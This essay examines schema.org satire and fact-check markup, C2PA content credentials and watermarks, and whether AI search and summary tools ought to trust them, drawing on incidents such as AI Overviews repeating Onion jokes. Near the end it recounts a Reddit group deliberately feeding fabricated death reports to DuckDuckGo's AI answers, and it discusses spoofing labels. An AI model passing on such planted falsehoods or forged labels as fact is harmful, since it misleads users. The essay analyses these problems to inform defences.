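# Machine-readable satire, fact-check and provenance labels, and whether AI systems should trust them

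## What the labels say and how software reads them

A publisher-supplied label is a short statement that a publisher writes about a piece of content, for software rather than for readers. It may give the genre of an article, the verdict of a fact check or the history of a photograph. Search engines and social platforms have read such labels for years, and AI systems that search the web, summarise pages and verify images can read them too. A system honours a label when it lets the label change what it treats as true, cites or shows, without other evidence that the label is accurate. Whether AI systems should do this depends a good deal on what the labels contain and who vouches for them.

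Three invented examples show the main kinds of label. A humour site runs a story about a town council that plans to replace its potholes with smaller potholes, and marks it as a SatiricalArticle in the page's code. A fact-checking desk reviews the claim that drinking seawater cures migraine, and publishes a ClaimReview block with its article. The block is a few lines of code that give the claim, the name of the person who made it and the verdict, "False". A photographer takes a picture of a flood, and the camera adds to the image file a signed record of how it made the picture. This record is a content credential, and its format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

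### Structured data and schema.org

The satire tag and the ClaimReview block are both structured data, which means facts about a web page written into its code for software to read. Ordinary page code can mark a line of text as a heading, but it has no place to mark the heading as a joke because a browser doesn't need that information.

Publishers usually take their terms from schema.org. Naftiko's short profile, *Schema.org*, describes it as a community-driven vocabulary of types and properties for people, places, products, events and more, and names JSON-LD as the format publishers now commonly choose. JSON-LD is a plain-text notation of names and values. It normally sits in a part of the page that the browser does not display.

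Schema.org defines the terms, and site owners decide how to use them. Nobody inspects a page before its owner puts a type on it. Google and the schema.org community do count how many domains use each term and update the counts monthly, according to *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026).

### Genre labels for news

Schema.org's own guide, *Markup for News*, starts from a broad type, NewsArticle, for any article that reports news or gives background to it. The type is loose on purpose: an article still qualifies if it contains inaccuracies or mixes opinion with fact. Publishers who want to be more exact can choose a narrower type:

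- ReportageNewsArticle, for news reporting in the strict sense, in line with journalistic best practice
- AnalysisNewsArticle, for interpretation of the news
- OpinionNewsArticle, for comment
- BackgroundNewsArticle, for in-depth pieces on a standing subject such as climate change
- ReviewNewsArticle, for critics' reviews
- AdvertiserContentArticle, for material that an advertiser has paid for
- SatiricalArticle, for satire

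Most of this scheme follows the "type of work" indicators of the Trust Project, a journalism consortium. In the copy of the vocabulary hosted by MetaCPAN, an archive of Perl software, SatiricalArticle covers articles whose content is mainly satirical, "i.e. unlikely to be literally true". The type sits directly under Article in the hierarchy, not under NewsArticle, because plenty of satire does not imitate news; according to the definition, scholarly articles are satirised too. Software that looks only for NewsArticle and its subtypes would miss the pothole story, unless the humour site also labelled the page as a NewsArticle.

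*Markup for News* still listed all seven narrower types as "pending", or provisional, in early September 2026. Writing for the project in *Schema.org 6.0*, Brickley (2020) explained that new terms go into the pending area first so that practical experience can improve their definitions before they join the core. The guide dates its account of the news types to early 2017, so they have been provisional for most of a decade. Individual term pages now say "new" instead of "pending". Brickley (2023) made that change after he was repeatedly asked what "pending" meant, and he offered "new-ish" as the honest reading.

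Anyone can use a term while it is pending. In a mailing-list thread that Arnold (2019) quoted, Brickley told users that pending terms were fine and that Google just ignores markup it does not recognise. A humour site therefore risks nothing by tagging its satire, but it has no assurance that any program will act on the tag.

Schema.org covers satire in one other place, MediaReview, a type that fact-checkers use to rate images, videos and recordings, usually other people's. Zazuko's *MediaReview*, another hosted copy of the vocabulary, still describes the definition as a work in progress. One of the available ratings is satire or parody, and *SatireOrParodyContent* says the item must have been made as political or humorous commentary and must be presented that way. If a stranger reshares a comedian's clip without that context, the fact-checker is more likely to rate it "missing context". The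 SatiricalArticle tag has no equivalent rating for lost context. It describes one page and isn't carried over when somebody copies the text elsewhere.

### Inside a ClaimReview block

ClaimReview is not provisional. MetaCPAN's copy defines it as a fact-checking review of claims that some other work makes or reports. Here is an invented block for the seawater case, without the opening line that names the vocabulary:

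```json
{
  "@type": "ClaimReview",
  "url": "/checks/seawater-migraine",
  "author": { "@type": "Organization", "name": "Harbour Fact Desk" },
  "claimReviewed": "Drinking seawater cures migraine",
  "itemReviewed": {
    "@type": "Claim",
    "author": { "@type": "Person", "name": "J. Marlowe" },
    "datePublished": "2026-09-20",
    "appearance": {
      "@type": "OpinionNewsArticle",
      "headline": "The cure your doctor ignores"
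    }
  },
  "reviewRating": {
    "@type": "Rating",
    "ratingValue": 1,
    "worstRating": 1,
    "bestRating": 5,
    "alternateName": "False"
  }
}
```

The fields work as follows, on the account in Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*:

- `url` is the address of the full fact check, which must be on the same domain as the page that carries the block.
- `author`, at the top level, is the publisher of the fact check.
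- `claimReviewed` is a summary of the claim, preferably under 75 characters.
- `itemReviewed` describes the claim as a thing in its own right: who made it, when it entered public discussion and where it appeared.
- `reviewRating` is the verdict, as a number on a scale and as words.

The block has two author fields, one naming Harbour Fact Desk, which wrote the check, and the other naming Marlowe, who made the claim. A program that ignores the nesting and takes the nearest name could attribute the seawater cure claim to Harbour Fact Desk, which debunked it. A program also can't interpret a rating of 1 without knowing which end of the scale is worst. Fact-checkers' rating schemes differ, particularly for verdicts in the middle, so Google asks each publisher to document what its numbers mean. The words in `alternateName` are a safer guide to the verdict than the number.

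A revision of the format introduced the separate Claim object. *Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021), which draws on work at the British fact-checker Full Fact, describes a claim as a statement by an author that appears in one or more locations. This lets a fact-checker attach one verdict to a rumour that has appeared in many places. The article also recommends linking to entries in Wikidata, an open database, so that software can tell which person or place a claim concerns and group related checks.

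Google illustrates the format with a sample page titled "The world is flat" that has an empty body. The verdict, "False", appears only in the structured data, so a program that reads the title and skips the markup gets the claim without the correction. Real fact checks also give the verdict in the article, and Google's guidelines require the two to agree, but the format itself doesn't enforce this.

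### How a content credential works

Anyone who can edit a web page can write any of the markup above, or change it later without leaving a trace. C2PA set out to make a label that software can check for alterations. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021. C2PA's *News* reports that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024 and TikTok in July 2026.

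In version 2.3 of its technical specification, C2PA (2026) uses a photograph as the leading example. The flood picture would go through these steps:

1. **Statements.** The camera writes a set of assertions about the picture, such as the device that took it and perhaps the location, with a thumbnail. Editing programs can later add the actions they performed, and an AI image generator can record that it made the picture.
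2. **A hash.** The camera runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short fixed-length code. Change one pixel and the code comes out different. The camera stores this code as a further assertion, which C2PA calls a hard binding because it ties the statements to this file and no other. The calculation has to skip the stretch of the file that will hold the credential itself, since the camera cannot hash a record that it has not finished writing.
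3. **A claim.** The camera lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a single record. C2PA calls this record the claim. It has nothing to do with the claims that fact-checkers review.
4. **A signature.** The camera signs the claim with a private key. Anybody who has the matching public key can confirm that this private key produced the signature and that the claim has not changed since.
5. **A certificate.** A public key on its own is an anonymous string of digits. A certificate, in the X.509 format that websites also use, ties the key to a named holder, and a certification authority vouches for the tie.
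6. **A trust list.** Somebody then has to vouch for the authority, and C2PA does this by keeping a list of the ones it accepts. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, a manufacturer must put its product through a conformance and security evaluation before an authority on the list will issue a certificate, and the certificate records how much scrutiny the product passed.

The camera packs the assertions, the claim and the signature together and embeds them in the image file. This package is called a content credential, or a manifest in the technical documents.

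A validator, the program that checks credentials, hashes the file again and compares the result with the stored code. It checks each assertion against the hash in the claim and tests the signature against the public key. It then checks that the certificate was in date when the camera signed, that the authority has not revoked it, and that it leads back to a name on the trust list. A time-stamp from an independent authority shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid, so the credential can stay valid long after the certificate has expired.

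The specification has three grades for the outcome. A Well-Formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A Valid manifest also has a sound signature, from a certificate that was in date and had not been revoked. A Trusted manifest meets all these conditions and has a certificate that the validator accepts. A credential that is Valid but not Trusted has not been altered since it was signed, but the signer may have made the certificate themselves, so the identity on it may be false.

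Whether a signer counts as "trusted" also depends on the validator, so two compliant tools can give different results for the same photograph. Every validator must include C2PA's list for the coalition's own signing certificates, but it may add others and may let users keep a private list of signers they accept. Its makers may also choose whether to keep recognizing the interim trust list that C2PA ran before the current one.

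When a picture editor opens the flood photograph in a program that supports C2PA, the program keeps the camera's manifest and adds a new one that lists the original as an "ingredient". The validator usually doesn't have the original file, so it can't recompute the camera's hash. It has to rely on the editing program's record that the ingredient passed validation when it was imported, as C2PA acknowledges in its plain-language explainer. If someone cropped the picture at some point in a program that doesn't support credentials, whoever signs next implicitly vouches for the crop.

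### What a valid signature establishes

If the validator reports that the manifest is Trusted and that the file matches, this shows only that the holder of a particular certificate signed the manifest's statements and that the bytes the hash covers have not changed since.

The signer is normally the company whose hardware or software made the credential, not the photographer or the newspaper, as Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains. Earlier versions of the standard covered the identity of people and organisations, but C2PA removed that from the core in version 2.0 in January 2024, as Quinn (2025) recounts in a presentation for the press-standards body IPTC. C2PA cites privacy as the reason. An optional extension now lets a named person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and attach it to the file. Without the extension, the signature on the flood picture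 identifies a make of camera. This is slightly at odds with the coalition's own explainer, which illustrates the value of credentials with a publisher whose name the audience recognises.

A hash can leave out parts of the file other than the credential. Under the standard, validators flag these omissions with a notice, not a failure, so an AI system that reads only "passed" or "failed" would miss them.

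The people who build and recommend the technology acknowledge that it does not establish whether the statements are true. C2PA's principles rule out value judgments on whether provenance data is good or bad. Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, a founding member of C2PA, write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true" and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. *Content Credentials* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, treats a credential as a set of claims that some entity has verifiably signed.

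A valid signature does not make the signed statements accurate, because a signer can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. Even when the statements are accurate, the picture may not mean what it seems to mean. C2PA's security notes give the example of someone who photographs a high-definition television. The camera's signed record of what came through the lens is accurate, but the viewer takes the picture for one of a real event. Cryptography cannot solve either problem, because neither is a fault in the cryptography.

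A missing credential also proves little, because attaching one is optional. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials, then argues against assuming anything from their presence or absence alone. The NSA and its partners agree, since people may withhold provenance for privacy or lack the technology, but they expect that the public may grow suspicious of files without credentials once credentials become common. An AI system could easily learn to treat such files as suspect too.

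### Watermarks and fingerprints

A signature exposes tampering with a credential, but it does not prevent the whole credential from being removed, which leaves the picture usable. This removal, whether deliberate or accidental, is called stripping, and two companion techniques exist to address it.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. Young and colleagues describe an encoder that changes the image or sound so slightly that people hardly notice, and a decoder that can recover the signal even after the file has been altered somewhat. The signal is often little more than a reference number for a fuller record stored elsewhere. Software computes a fingerprint from the picture's own features, without adding anything to the file, and looks for a near match in a database. C2PA calls both watermarks and fingerprints soft bindings. They can reconnect a file with a credential that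 has been removed from it, but the link is looser than the one a hash provides. Young and colleagues favour a signed credential backed by a watermark, and would reserve fingerprints for manual forensic work.

All of this works much better for images, audio and video than for prose. Paraphrasing can remove a text watermark. Young and colleagues consider only a few text formats, such as PDF and Office documents, suitable for signed metadata. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added a way to embed credentials in unstructured text, but for now most labels on articles are schema.org markup, while most on photographs are metadata.

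### Three differences that matter

Whether a label should be believed depends on whether anyone signed it, whether it describes the publisher's own content or someone else's, and whether it is about the content's truth or only its provenance, meaning its origin and history.

| Label | Signed? | What it describes | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatiricalArticle and other genre types | No | Usually the publisher's own article | How to take the piece |
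| ClaimReview | No | Someone else's claim | Truth |
| MediaReview | No | Usually someone else's image, video or audio | Manipulation and context |
| Ordinary photo metadata (Exif, IPTC) | No | The file it sits in | Provenance |
| Content credential | Yes | The file it sits in | Provenance |

An unsigned label has some value when a program fetches the pothole story directly from the humour site, because the satire tag came from the site's own server. But anyone who copies the story can remove the tag or replace it with ReportageNewsArticle, and the copy will show no trace of the change. Spoofing means attaching a false label in this way, or moving a genuine one to content it does not describe.

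Labels that publishers put on their own content differ from labels they put on other people's mainly in motive. A publisher that labels its own work as reportage flatters itself. Labeling it as an advertisement or a joke goes against the publisher's interest, because it gives up some credibility or reach, so the publisher has less reason to lie. A fact-checker has no such stake in Marlowe's article but no authority over it either, so its verdict is only as good as its checking. The two kinds of label can also mix. In Google's ClaimReview example, the fact-checker's markup gives the article being checked the type OpinionNewsArticle, so a program can find a genre label that the article's publisher never chose and might dispute.

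Of the labels in the table, only ClaimReview directly records a judgment about whether a claim is right. A credential that marks a chart as AI-generated doesn't show whether the chart's figures are correct. Genre labels fall somewhere in between. The satire tag indicates that the piece as a whole is not literal, but the council and the potholes in the story may be real.

### Where an AI system meets a label

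Labels can first reach an AI system through its training data. Developers could use them to sort material before training, for instance to set aside AI-generated images, or could leave them in the text for the model to learn from. The NSA and its partners recommend credentials partly because models can degrade when they train on the output of earlier models, and labels would help developers avoid generated media. The agencies also mention a "do not train" tag for creators who want to keep their work out of training data. C2PA later clarified, in January 2026, that its specification contains no standard assertion on text and data mining, so such a tag has to be a custom addition.

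AI systems may also encounter labels on pages they fetch to answer a question. A search index may have already read a page's ClaimReview block and can return the verdict with the search result. Alternatively, the system may download the page and convert it to plain text, which can remove the block before the text reaches the model. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens and whether models use the markup when it survives. A single wrong tag probably has little effect in training, where it is one among billions of documents, but it can change an answer that is based on the one page carrying it.

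Finally, a user may upload a file, such as the flood photograph, and ask whether it is real. The credential is stored in the file alongside the pixels, so a model that receives only the picture cannot see it, and it could not verify a signature by looking anyway. The system has to run a separate validator program and pass its report to the model, which must then explain what "Trusted" means to a user who asked whether the photograph is real. Each watermark also needs its own decoder, and some owners restrict access to theirs. Young and colleagues advise extra safeguards before making a detector public, because attackers can use it to test their attempts.

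## The case for honouring publishers' labels

Hardly anyone argues that AI systems should believe every label, but different groups argue for honouring particular kinds. Fact-checkers want machines to use their verdicts, AI companies want other software to recognise the images they sign, and the EU has passed a law that gives some force to what media companies declare about themselves. These efforts all rest on the idea that whoever made or checked a piece of content often knows something about it that a machine can't work out from the content alone. This section starts with satire, because satirists write it to look like something else.

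### What the publisher knows

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above search results for users across the United States. Soon after, when people asked how many rocks to eat, Google recommended at least one small rock a day. Many of the screenshots shared that month were fake, but Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* confirmed that this answer was real. The advice came from The Onion, an American satirical site. According to The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*, the wording followed a 2021 Onion headline almost exactly, and a search for the colour of the CIA's highlighters returned another Onion joke, from 2005, as fact.

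A list of well-known humour sites would not have been enough to prevent this, because the Overview cited ResFrac, a site that had copied The Onion's article, as the Irish news outlet The Journal (2024) reported. Google's blog post *AI Overviews* described the source as the website of a geological software provider, a firm that might be expected to know about rocks. Google attributed the error to a "data void". Practically nobody had asked the question before and hardly any page treated it seriously, so a system that compared sources would have found little to compare. A satire tag would have helped only if ResFrac's copy had carried one.

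Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes, one of which limited how much satire and humour AI Overviews could use. To apply that limit, the software has to identify which pages are satire. Google did not explain how it does this, but a publisher's tag is the most direct way to identify them.

The Needling, a Seattle site that bills itself as "Seattle's Only Real Fake News", had the same trouble. In a 2022 story, it had geologists promise that Mount Rainier would not erupt in the reader's lifetime, "with Possible Exception of Very End". The technology site GeekWire reported that the story appeared in AI Overviews for searches about the volcano erupting for a few days before somebody fixed it. Alexa Vaughn, who founded The Needling, also complained about Meta's AI summaries of Facebook comments. Under a link to a Needling story, one summary described some commenters as sceptical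 about the report's claims. Vaughn objected that she couldn't turn the summaries off. If Meta read satire tags, Vaughn could at least have used one to tell its software what it was summarising.

A story about roundabouts in Cwmbran is better evidence for labels than either of these cases, because a careful reader can get both of those jokes without help. Ben Black runs Cwmbran Life, a community news site for a new town in Wales, and used to publish one invented story every April Fools' Day. In 2020 he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the figure and a quote from a resident. He marked the story as a prank that afternoon, but by the next day a larger national news site had picked it up without his permission, and he never got that version taken down. Black told the BBC, in *'Google AI presented my April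 Fools' story as real news'*, that he had forgotten about the story until 1 April 2025, when he searched for his old stories and found Google's AI tool reporting the record.

The claim is plausible, since new towns do have a lot of roundabouts and somewhere has to have the most. The source doesn't mark it as a joke either. TechSpot suggested that language models probably know about outlets like The Onion and treat them differently, whereas Cwmbran Life is an actual news site. That is a guess about the models, but no site-wide rule would work well here. A search engine that trusted Cwmbran Life would let in its one false story a year, but blocking the site would also exclude genuine local news. A tag on the single page avoids both problems, and Black was one of very few people who could have confidently supplied it on the morning of 1 April 2020.

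However, Black did label the story in words within hours, and Google repeated it anyway. The AI tool may have been drawing on copies, since the BBC's screenshot shows an article about the same record, from a driving-lesson website, directly beneath the summary. If so, no label on Black's page, in words or in code, would have made a difference.

It is also unclear whether any of these pages had a machine-readable label. GeekWire, the BBC and the reports on the rocks answer describe what readers could see, and none of them mentions a SatiricalArticle tag. So the cases don't show that Google ignored a tag, that a tag would have worked, or how common the problem is. Axios' *Google's AI summaries cause headaches and spawn memes* quotes Google as saying that such examples came from very uncommon queries. Supporters of labels can fairly say that all three publishers were open about their jokes and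 that adding a tag would have taken one line of code.

### Verdicts that software can use

Fact-checkers have made the case for labels more explicitly, partly because Google stopped displaying ClaimReview in its search results in June 2025. They needed a reason to keep writing it, and several pointed to AI.

Poynter (2025), the American journalism institute, collected views on ClaimReview, the tag that fact-checkers add to their articles. Glenn Kessler, then The Washington Post's Fact Checker columnist and one of the small group that created ClaimReview in 2015, hoped it would be useful for language models. Bill Adair of Duke University urged fact-checkers to keep tagging their work because this might lead to new ways of informing AI search or of distributing fact checks. He also saw the tag as a practical way to tell good fact checks from the junk around them. By then fact-checkers had tagged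 more than 250,000 articles, and some were already using the markup to give cues to chatbots.

A fact check is hard for a program to summarise because it has to repeat the false claim, often in the headline, and may take several paragraphs to reach a verdict. A program that picks the wrong paragraph can spread the rumour. The argument for ClaimReview is that it puts the claim, the claimant and the verdict in separate fields. The British fact-checker Full Fact complained in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that Google's new, plainer results left out the conclusion and so could mislead people. It also wrote that the work it had put into explaining its conclusions was now "thrown into the mix with a hodgepodge of other websites".

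Full Fact is not a neutral party. It disclosed that Google's charitable arm funded its technical tools from 2019 to 2025, and that Facebook paid it in 2019 to train other fact-checkers to use ClaimReview. Still, its complaint applies equally to an AI system that strips out the markup and reads only the remaining text.

Full Fact (2026) has some evidence that human verdicts improve what chatbots tell people. From February 2026, its reporters took claims they were about to debunk, wrote a neutral question about each, and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models shortly before publishing the article and again afterwards. Over the first five months they counted 39 major errors, of which, by their own list, 33 came before publication and six after.

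Three models had accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane, but all three changed their answers after the fact check appeared. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to reject an AI-generated image of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II mission, while two other Gemini models continued to call it real. Grok also dropped an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

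The companies disputed how representative this was. Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them on the Gemini website. OpenAI made a similar point about the developer channel, and also objected that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. These are reasonable objections to the error count, but they matter less to the comparison of answers before and after publication. That comparison has a different limitation, because models that search the web might also have picked up other outlets' debunkings in the meantime.

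A bigger gap is that Full Fact did not test the markup. The models that corrected themselves may have used the text of the articles rather than the markup. The trial supports the view that AI systems do better when they can find a human verdict, but it leaves open whether they need that verdict in structured form. No format could have prevented most of the errors, because they came before there was any verdict to find.

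### Labels that software can check

A system that honours a satire tag or a ClaimReview block has to trust whoever wrote it. With a signed credential, the system can at least confirm who signed it. A fact check takes a reporter hours or days, while software can verify a signature almost instantly and repeat the check across millions of files.

OpenAI has built a service on this idea. It has attached content credentials to images since 2024, and it announced two additions in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 2026). The first was SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that OpenAI now embeds in its images as a backup in case the credential is lost. The second was a web page where anyone can upload an image to find out whether it came from OpenAI's tools. In July the company added audio and opened the check to other developers' software through an API,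 so a fact-checker's or platform's own program can send in a file and get a result. In October it began extending the work to text in the EU, where the AI Act requires it.

An image gets two results, one for the credential and one for the watermark. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, its guide for developers, the result for the credential has these main fields:

- `outcome`, which is "detected" only if the manifest names OpenAI as its issuer and records that AI generated the image
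- `validation_state`, which can be trusted, valid, invalid or not present
- `issuer`, the organisation behind the manifest
- `model` and `generated_at`, for the AI model and the time, where the manifest has them

The checker gives no overall verdict, and its credential and watermark results can differ. In OpenAI's sample response, it finds a trusted credential but no watermark.

The fields are easy to misread. If a picture editor submits the photograph of the flood with the camera's credential intact, the outcome will be "not detected", because OpenAI did not make the picture, even though the other fields may name the camera's manufacturer and describe the manifest as trusted. A program that checked only the outcome would miss the most useful information in the file. "Detected" also needs care, because OpenAI accepts manifests that are valid but not trusted, and under C2PA's grading these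 may rest on a certificate that no recognised authority backs. A cautious developer would check both the outcome and whether the manifest is trusted.

OpenAI's help page warns that a signal does not guarantee that content is accurate, unedited, legally owned or in its proper context, and that the tool does not identify who made something or why. OpenAI draws no conclusion when the tool finds nothing, because the file may have lost its metadata, come from an older model, or come from another company's AI, which the tool doesn't try to detect. The company recommends human review for high-stakes decisions.

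OpenAI's API also limits checking at scale. It takes one file per request, with audio of at most a minute, and OpenAI sets strict rate limits to prevent misuse, although organisations can apply for higher ones. Anyone can run a C2PA validator on their own computer as often as they like, so credentials are easier to check in bulk than watermarks.

I think the strongest argument for this kind of label on OpenAI's behalf concerns who writes it.

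OpenAI signs its AI images before users receive them. Someone who wants to pass one off as a photograph can remove the label but cannot decide what it contains.

### A declaration with legal force

European law already gives some weight to what publishers declare about themselves. Under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, a media company can declare its status to a very large online platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before the platform removes that company's content, it has to give notice and reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026).

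The company declares, among other things, that it is editorially independent of governments and political parties, that it answers to a regulator or a recognised press council, and that it does not publish AI-generated content without human review. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026). The form is mostly a list of boxes to tick, with a date, an electronic signature and a test to keep out bots. Companies may attach evidence, but a platform should not reject a declaration for lacking it.

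So platforms start by taking the publisher's word, and the safeguards come afterwards. Platforms should publish the declarations in machine-readable form so that fact-checkers and other civil society groups can look for false ones. If a platform has reasonable doubt about whether a company answers to a regulator or press council, it should ask that body. If the body confirms it and the rest of the declaration holds up, the platform should accept the declaration at once. It may later invalidate the declaration if the company no longer meets the conditions. The Commission wrote these arrangements partly with disinformation outlets in mind, including some that foreign states control, because they could exploit the protection.

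This is a fairly close model for honouring labels, but the law covers content moderation by platforms and doesn't require a chatbot to accept a publisher's declaration. A declaration also describes the company, not its articles, so Cwmbran Life could make every required statement truthfully and still publish the story about the roundabouts. The checks also depend on an outside body, such as a press council that can confirm a newspaper's membership, and no equivalent body can confirm that a page is satire.

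### Would the labels be honest?

The Onion, The Needling and Ben Black did not want to fool anyone for long. Their cases show that AI systems need information about what kind of content they are reading, but the cases are weak evidence of what would happen if publishers with worse intentions started writing labels.

In June 2026, Search Assist, the AI answer feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, falsely told users that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) traced the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit group that sets out to feed misinformation to AI models. The story therefore wasn't satire in any useful sense, unlike the rocks and roundabouts cases, although *AI search engines may mistake satire for facts, experts warn* (Mallick, 2026) attributed it to a satirical Reddit post a month after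 the incident. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that its tool had been "deliberately tricked", and it fixed the result.

People who want an AI system to treat a false report of the president's death as true will not tag it as satire. If they use a tag at all, they will choose NewsArticle, and a system that trusted that tag would do worse than one that ignored it.

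Defenders of labels can reply that this is a reason to be careful with labels that raise a system's trust, whereas a satire tag lowers it. A liar therefore gains little by adding one. The system loses nothing by honouring the tag, so long as it doesn't treat untagged pages as sincere. OpenAI follows the same rule when its checker finds no signal. On this view, the tag would have identified jokes from honest publishers, and DuckDuckGo would have needed another defence against the rest anyway.

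The reply works well for satire, but not in every case. *How a disinformation network exploited satire to become a popular source* (Funke, 2020) describes a network that used satire to spread false news on Facebook. A publisher like that might want a satire tag as an excuse. Readers don't see page code, so the publisher could present a story to them as real news and point to the tag if a platform objected. Even then, an AI system that honoured the tag would be right not to believe the story.

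ClaimReview is harder to defend in this way, because a verdict of "False" lowers trust in somebody else's work. Adair wants the tag to separate good fact checks from junk, but a junk site can add the same markup. A system that honours ClaimReview must therefore first decide, by some other means, which fact-checkers to believe.

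## The case for ignoring labels and judging the content

Sceptics about labels focus on incentives, asking what a publisher gains by adding a label and who will start adding it once software rewards it. They don't need to show that any particular label is false. Search engineers have made similar arguments since the 1990s, and the man who proposed the satire tag raised a version of the problem in the email proposing it.

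### Would satirists use a satire tag?

In April 2012 Dan Brickley wrote to a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body, about a story that had fooled a friend. A site called the Free Wood Post had invented a remark by Mitt Romney, then running for US president, about his ancestors owning slaves. The friend did a quick search, thought the story looked real enough and shared it. The site's disclaimer was on another page. Brickley (2012) found plenty of metadata in the story's own code, but the schema.org type was just Article.

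He wondered whether a SatiricalArticle type could catch on, and at first thought not. Most of its obvious uses would "slow the viral spread of fake outrageous news around the Web", and he presumed that satirical sites got much of their traffic from people reposting shocking stories. He thought publishers such as The Onion were unlikely to support it. He allowed that publishers might have other reasons to use it, such as wanting a disclaimer, and asked whether anyone on the list knew such publishers and could ask them. Third parties could also write the labels, but he called that "an old old story".

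Replies came over the next ten days. Jason Douglas of Google asked if Brickley wanted the schema.org equivalent of a winking smiley. Someone posting as PDEC Research proposed a "parody bit", so that software could "throw a parody exception" when the content looked odd. Christine Connors liked the idea, whether publishers or third parties applied the tag, and compared it to Reuters' feed of strange news, Oddly Enough.

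The thread then turned to vocabulary. Egor Antonov of the Russian search company Yandex pointed out that Article already had a "genre" property, and thought it bad practice to create a type with no properties of its own. Evan Sandhaus of The New York Times preferred the genre list maintained by the press-standards body IPTC, which had no entry for satire, though he expected to add one by June. Brickley agreed to that approach, and Jean-Pierre Evain of the European Broadcasting Union then recommended a television vocabulary that already had a satire entry. Nobody answered Brickley's question about publishers, though Peter Olson of Marvel offered to try some contacts in the comedy world. Nobody discussed the incentive problem either, and schema.org later adopted the type anyway.

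Brickley was guessing, in an email he headed "thinking out loud", and his guess probably fits some publishers better than others. Most people who share an Onion story know what The Onion is, so a tag in the page code would do it little harm. A tag would do more harm to a site whose stories are regularly mistaken for news. If that is right, the satirists whose work is most likely to fool software are also the least likely to tag it.

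Labels on AI-generated content raise the same difficulty. In the economic model of *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), audiences value AI content less only when it is labeled. Where disclosure is voluntary, creators risk this penalty only if the platform detects the AI. Once AI content is good enough, every creator in the model uses it despite that risk. The penalty is an assumption of the model, not a result, but it is a reasonable assumption, and it gives anyone with something to disclose a reason not to.

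This argument is awkward for a sceptic, though, because the drawback that keeps satirists from using the tag is also the reason to believe them when they do. Brickley's point is a good reason not to build a system that depends on satire tags, but it isn't a reason to ignore a tag that is present.

### What search engines learned from keywords

The sceptics have better evidence about labels that flatter the publisher. In the 1990s a site owner could list words describing a page in a line of its code called the keywords meta tag, which browsers do not display. Some search engines treated those words as part of the page's text. ClickZ's 2002 column *Death of a Meta Tag* traces the tag's history. Infoseek and AltaVista supported it from early 1996, Inktomi followed in the middle of that year, and by mid-1997 Lycos had become the fourth of the seven major engines to do so. Site owners filled the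 tag with misleading or repeated words. Lycos quietly dropped it in 1998, and AltaVista did so in 2002, blaming the "high incidence of keyword repetition and spam".

Brin and Page (1998), in the paper that introduced Google's search engine, wrote that metadata efforts had "largely failed" on the web because people abused any text that users don't see. ClickZ reported that Google never supported the keywords tag, but Google (2009) wrote that it "began disregarding" the tag many years earlier because of the abuse. The prototype in the 1998 paper indexed words in meta tags, in the same class as words in titles, which fits Google's account better.

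Google's 2009 post gives an example with two invented companies. Bob copies the keywords from Alice's site and adds "AliceCo" to his own list, hoping to catch people who search for Alice. Google told Alice not to worry, because the keywords tag had no effect on ranking. Google still sometimes used the description tag, which is also hidden text written by the site owner, as the summary under a search result. A false description can mislead a searcher who sees that result, but it can't move the page above an honest competitor because Google didn't use the description for ranking.

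Cory Doctorow (2001) made the broader argument in *Metacrap*, an essay that people still cite against schemes of this kind. He called a world of complete and reliable metadata "a pipe-dream" and listed seven obstacles to it, the first of which is "People lie." His examples include spam with subject lines like "Re: The information you requested" and pornographic links that appeared near the top of AltaVista's results for ordinary searches.

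Several of the other obstacles don't involve lying. He wrote that people are lazy and leave their files untitled. They are careless even when it hurts their sales. He found nine eBay listings for "Plam Pilots", whose sellers were losing bids because of the typo. People are also poor judges of themselves. When the ratings company Nielsen asked families to keep diaries of their viewing, they reported watching a lot of *Masterpiece Theater*, but boxes attached to their television sets recorded a lot of Jerry Springer. Reasonable people also describe the same thing differently, which matters for satire because some people may call a piece satire while others call it a hoax.

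Doctorow still thought metadata was useful "if taken with a sufficiently large pinch of salt". But he had more trust in what software can observe for itself, above all the links between pages, which show what other people think of a page rather than what its owner says about it.

Google tries to tie structured data labels to something observable. Its current *General structured data guidelines* forbid site owners from marking up content that visitors can't see and require the markup to truly represent the page. One example of a violation is a woodworking site that labels its instructions as recipes. Google acknowledges that automated tools can't easily test these quality rules. A page that breaks them can lose its "rich results", the enhanced listings with extras such as star ratings, but the penalty doesn't affect its ranking, so a site caught lying mostly loses the benefit that the label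 was supposed to bring.

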